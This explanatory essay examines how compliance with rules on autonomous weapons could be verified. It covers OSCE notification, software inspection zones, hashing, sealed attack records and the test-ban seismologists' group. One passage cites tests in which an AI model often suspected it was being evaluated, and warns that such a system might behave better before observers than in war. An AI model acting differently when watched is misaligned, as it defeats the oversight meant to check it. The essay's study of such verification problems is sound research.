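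### Notice and invited observers

The usual model for openness about military activity is the Vienna Document, in which the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States and Russia, agreed to tell one another about large exercises in advance. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) gives the thresholds as 9,000 troops for notice and 13,000 for inviting observers.

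Those figures suit a continent whose governments worry about surprise invasion. A trial of an autonomous fighter may involve only two jets and a few dozen engineers, so a notification rule for AI would need a different trigger. For instance, it could require notice whenever a new type of uncrewed vehicle fires a weapon or new software takes control of a combat aircraft.

The notice could also include who or what would be flying and who would authorise the use of weapons. Foreign sensors could not provide this information about the recent trials, and the developers chose when to announce the trials and how much to disclose. Outsiders would struggle to detect a false entry in the notice, but an engineer who leaked the truth would expose a clear breach.

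The Vienna Document also covers new weapons. Under wording the OSCE adopted before the document's last revision, the first member to deploy a new type of major weapon has to demonstrate it to the others within a year. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* now lets a state hold the demonstration before it formally deploys the weapon. Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests extending these demonstrations to weapons that use AI. A host could show an armoured vehicle navigating cross-country by itself without disclosing the algorithm or the training data, and might be keen to do so because the display would advertise its strength. Miotto, who works for the OSCE, thinks software inspections and observation of military activities are too intrusive to be likely.

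A demonstration can show that a weapon is able to do something, but it is poor evidence that the weapon can't. Suppose observers ask the host to cut a drone's radio link in mid-flight. If the drone then picks a target and attacks it, they have seen an autonomous weapon. If it flies home, they have learned only that this version of the software, in this mode, did not attack that day. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be under evaluation. A command-post aid built on such a model might therefore behave better in front of observers than in a war, even if its owner did not intend to cheat.

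Miotto does not expect the OSCE to extend the document to AI soon, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine has destroyed the necessary trust. Miotto proposes voluntary steps instead. OSCE members set some precedent for this by adopting 16 voluntary measures on cyber security between 2013 and 2016, a period that includes Russia's annexation of Crimea. One of Miotto's more practical ideas is to use the document's existing contact points when, for example, a fault sends an autonomous drone across a border. But China, Israel and Australia are not OSCE members, so even a full set of European rules would leave out several of the countries developing these weapons.

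### Inspecting software and chips

To be certain that no program in a drone could order an attack, an inspector would have to read all of the drone's software, which no air force would allow. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a narrower inspection. A drone has separate subsystems for navigation, communication, fuel, weapon release and other functions, and inspectors need to see only the ones that matter for the rule they are checking.

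Mittelsteadt calls the parts open to inspection verification zones and the closed parts quarantine zones. Inspectors assume that AI controls everything in a quarantine zone. If the rule is that only a person may order an attack, the inspection would go roughly like this:

1. The states agree that the weapon-release subsystem is a verification zone.
2. Inspectors trace every connection through which it can receive a command.
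3. If a command to fire can arrive from a quarantine zone, the drone fails.
4. If commands to fire can come only from a human operator, through parts that inspectors can examine, it passes.

A short program called a checkpoint would control what enters the zone. It could accept target coordinates from a navigation program but block an order to fire from the same source. Inspectors could probably understand a program that simple and would not need to know how the drone navigates or recognises a tank.

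This clever approach reduces the secrecy problem and fits the American drone wingmen quite well, since their software may do almost everything except decide to release a weapon. Mittelsteadt concedes that existing weapons are not built this way. Their subsystems are often too entangled to separate, the checkpoint might slow them down, and opening part of a weapon to inspectors could help hackers. A checkpoint also can verify that an order is valid, but not that a person gave it. If the owner installs a program at the control station that approves every target, the drone will pass inspection and still attack without a human decision.

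Mittelsteadt also suggested looking for specialised AI chips, expecting them to run most AI systems soon. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, gives more weight to their absence, because a drone with such a chip may still leave every attack to a person, whereas a drone without one probably lacks autonomous capabilities. But Mittelsteadt notes that an ordinary processor may be enough for small drones. A large uncrewed jet is likely to need AI chips for permitted tasks, so inspecting the chips would reveal little about either kind of aircraft.

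Newer work has not removed the main obstacles. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, still calls it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a weapon could not attack autonomously. Daley cites recent research that measured how much a check reveals beyond its intended answer, and reduced this extra disclosure in six narrow tasks. The research is useful but far from a method for examining a combat aircraft whose owner may be hostile.

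### Software changes after the inspection

The main objection to all of these checks, including witnessed trials, is that the owner can update the software afterwards. Mittelsteadt accepts that an inspection gives certainty only in the very short term.

One reply is to monitor the software continuously with a cryptographic hash, a short code like those proposed for checking data centres without seeing their contents. Mittelsteadt ran the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis through a common hash function and got 64 characters. Inspectors could keep the hash of an approved program without keeping the program itself. A device on the drone could recalculate the hash from time to time and transmit it, and a mismatch would mean the software had changed.

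A mismatch would not show whether the change was illegal. Armies update their software so often that inspectors would face constant alarms, and Lamberth and Scharre fear that some would come just before a conflict. The device also has to examine the program that is actually running, because a dishonest owner could store the approved version for the device to read and run another one.

Mittelsteadt's alternative is a sensor that learns the normal pattern of a working computer's faint radio emissions. Research funded by DARPA used a similar method to detect malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. But emissions change as circuits age, and power lines and radar jammers can distort them. A combat drone would face all these problems. A machine-learning model that processes varied data may also have no single normal pattern of emissions.

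The other reply is to fix the function in hardware. Lamberth and Scharre mention read-only memory, which software cannot overwrite, and chips built for a single purpose. An army is unlikely to accept fixed hardware for a targeting model, which it will want to retrain whenever the enemy changes its camouflage. It might accept it for something small that never needs to improve, such as Mittelsteadt's checkpoint. The two ideas work better together, because the owner could update everything else freely and inspectors would have to protect only one simple part.

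To cheat, technicians would then have to open each aircraft and replace or bypass that part. Doing this to a fleet of 500 jets would take much longer than sending out an update, and broken seals might reveal it, but altering a cheap drone might take a few minutes with a soldering iron. In both cases the program could still run at the control station, so inspectors would still need evidence of what happened there.

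### How a sealed record works

In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks after they happen instead of checking what a weapon might do. Altmann's 2024 article sets out the scheme in more detail. A treaty would require a responsible person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, with exceptions for close-range defences such as the American Phalanx gun, which shoots at incoming missiles. An international organisation would check compliance in six steps.

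1. The control console records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The record runs from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the order to attack. The state keeps it in a "black box".
2. A "glass box" on the console, whose design is public, calculates a hash of the record and adds the time of the order. The hash and the time together identify the attack.
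3. The weapon keeps its own record. A second glass box on board notes when the weapon fires and stores that time with a hash of the weapon's data.
4. The console sends its identifier to the weapon over the radio link. A copy in the weapon's glass box is evidence that the two were in contact.
5. The organisation collects the codes during regular inspections or over a secure connection. It still knows nothing about what the records contain.
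6. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for the original records of some attacks. It hashes them again and compares the results with the codes it already holds.

Gubrud and Altmann also propose giving the operator and the commander physical keys, without which the weapon would not work. Every remotely operated weapon would be registered, and inspectors would check that its glass box was properly installed.

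A hypothetical attack shows how the parts work together. On 4 March, a large drone is on patrol, controlled by a distant operator through a geostationary satellite.

| Time | Event | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 10:31:20 | A truck carrying rockets appears on the operator's screen | Video, in the console's black box |
| 10:31:38 | The operator marks the truck as the target | The command, the operator's hands and the codes from both keys |
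| 10:31:52.0 | The operator orders the attack | The time of the order, in the console's glass box |
| 10:31:52.6 | The drone launches a missile | The time of launch and a hash beginning b904, in the drone's glass box |
| 10:31:55 | The console seals its record and sends the identifier to the drone | A hash beginning 7c1e and the time of the order, in both glass boxes |

Inspectors copy the codes in April. In December they pick this attack at random, and the army hands over both original records. The inspectors run them through the same hash function and again get codes beginning 7c1e and b904, so nobody has altered the records since March.

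They then compare the times. The order came before the launch, as it should, and the gap of 0.6 seconds is plausible because a radio signal needs at least 0.24 seconds to reach the drone by that route. Finally, they watch the video. The truck was on screen for 32 seconds before the order, and the operator waited 14 seconds after marking it.

If the army had edited the video in the summer to remove a bus parked beside the truck, the hash would no longer match. If the drone had launched at 10:31:51, a second before the order, the times would show this. The army could refuse to hand anything over, but it would then have to explain why it could not produce a record it had sealed itself.

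### What the records leave open

A matching hash proves that a record has not changed since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was true at that moment. An army could feed staged video into the console, or tell a soldier to press the button whenever a program lit a lamp. Gubrud and Altmann admit that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. They would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment, and the video would help inspectors apply that standard. A record with half a second between the machine's suggestion and the order would look very different from the one above. But governments would first have to agree on how much a commander must look at the evidence before giving an order.

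The glass boxes would also need a time source that the owner could not adjust. If the drone's clock ran a second fast, a launch half a second before the order would appear to come after it.

Random checks are a real strength of the scheme because inspectors would not have to examine many records. If an army broke the rule in 1 per cent of its recorded attacks, and the records showed it, a random sample of 300 would include at least one violation with a probability of

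1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This holds whether the army carried out ten thousand attacks or a million. The organisation could also pick attacks that looked suspicious, for example because the weapon reacted unusually fast or a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could control.

Attacks that leave no record are harder to check. An army could use unregistered drones, or leave the glass boxes out of some registered ones. Investigators might find such a drone in the wreckage, and Kallenborn points out that a drone with no means of receiving orders would be strong evidence of autonomy. They could also take the known time of a strike and ask for every record sealed around then. An army that used a million drones a year would launch one every 32 seconds on average, so it would usually have a record from about the right time, but that record would show a different attack, and the army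 would have to explain why the one for the known strike was missing.

Cheap drones that destroy themselves on impact are the most common weapons, and they pose a bigger problem because their glass boxes would usually be destroyed too. Altmann would have such a drone send its data just before the attack to the control station, where equipment would calculate both hashes. This is the weakest form of the check, because the evidence would depend on a link that the enemy is trying to jam and on equipment the owner controls. Altmann considers the scheme's cost negligible compared with that of the weapons, which is plausible for a jet but less so for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

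An enemy who stole the database of codes could tell from the times how often an army attacked and when it was busiest. Altmann says the theft would give the enemy no useful intelligence, but this is true only of the hashes, which would be meaningless. The organisation could reduce the risk by collecting the codes only after some delay.

The scheme's main weakness is that it checks recorded attacks, not whether an autonomous mode exists. An army could develop such a mode, install it in every drone, obey the rule for years and switch the mode on at the start of a major war. It could then destroy its records or leave the treaty. Nitze's standard requires a warning early enough to deny the violator the benefit of the violation, so a check that comes months after an attack is too late. The scheme works better for enforcing a rule on conduct in war and for defending a state against a false accusation.

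States could try the method without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the codes and confirm on request that a recording was genuine, but acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically studied how states might cheat.

### The seismologists who prepared the test ban

Test ban monitoring did get that kind of study. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could cooperate in detecting seismic events. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the group lasted twenty years, with Ringdal as its scientific secretary throughout. A UN report from the group's later years lists contributions by experts from 32 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan and Iran.

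The group learned mainly by running trial versions of the network. In its first technical test, in 1984, countries exchanged simple measurements such as the arrival times of seismic waves. In 1987 the group agreed on a second test, in which countries would also exchange the full recordings. The third test began full operation on 1 January 1995, during the treaty negotiations, and was still running when France and China carried out their last nuclear explosions. Console's timeline in *The GSE Story* shows these experiments alongside the treaty talks. NORSAR (1996) judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four detection methods, largely because of the group's work.

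Negotiators therefore had a working prototype to refer to when they wrote the monitoring rules. The group did not bring about the treaty itself, because the full ban had to wait until the Cold War was over. The group's mandate left governments to judge whether the monitoring was good enough. This restriction probably helped the group survive, because a government could send its seismologists to Geneva without committing itself to stop testing.

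Daley wants a similar group for AI but calls the seismologists' group an imperfect model, because work on AI cannot wait twenty years and the seismologists had existing arms control institutions to build on. The new group would work in short cycles, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Government agencies, AI laboratories, chipmakers, cloud companies and independent scientists would test what a monitoring system can detect, what information it leaks and how soon it gives warning. Before each test they would agree on which methods of cheating to include, and afterward others would try to reproduce the results. A panel that both sides trusted would handle the most sensitive findings.

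The proposal is sensible but would be harder to carry out than the original. Seismologists could practise on earthquakes every day, and sharing the recordings revealed few secrets. Daley's group would focus mainly on large training runs, so realistic tests would need access to expensive hardware and to working methods that companies guard closely. Its results might also become outdated quickly, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing.

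Altmann's scheme would be an easier place to start. Altmann suggests testing it first in simulation and then in hardware trials with interested states, modelled on earlier projects such as Britain and Norway's rehearsal of the verified dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon. A few universities could build the glass boxes, fit them to unarmed drones and pay a rival team to try to forge the records. No government would have to reveal a real weapon. The results should also stay useful for longer than those from a study of a particular AI model, because the scheme checks who gave the order regardless of the drone's software.

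Russia and the United States would not agree in November even to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, so neither is likely to adopt sealed records soon. But the United States and the Soviet Union both sent experts to the seismologists' meetings in the 1980s, while they were still testing nuclear weapons and accusing each other of cheating. Russia and the United States might join a technical group again if it required no commitments.
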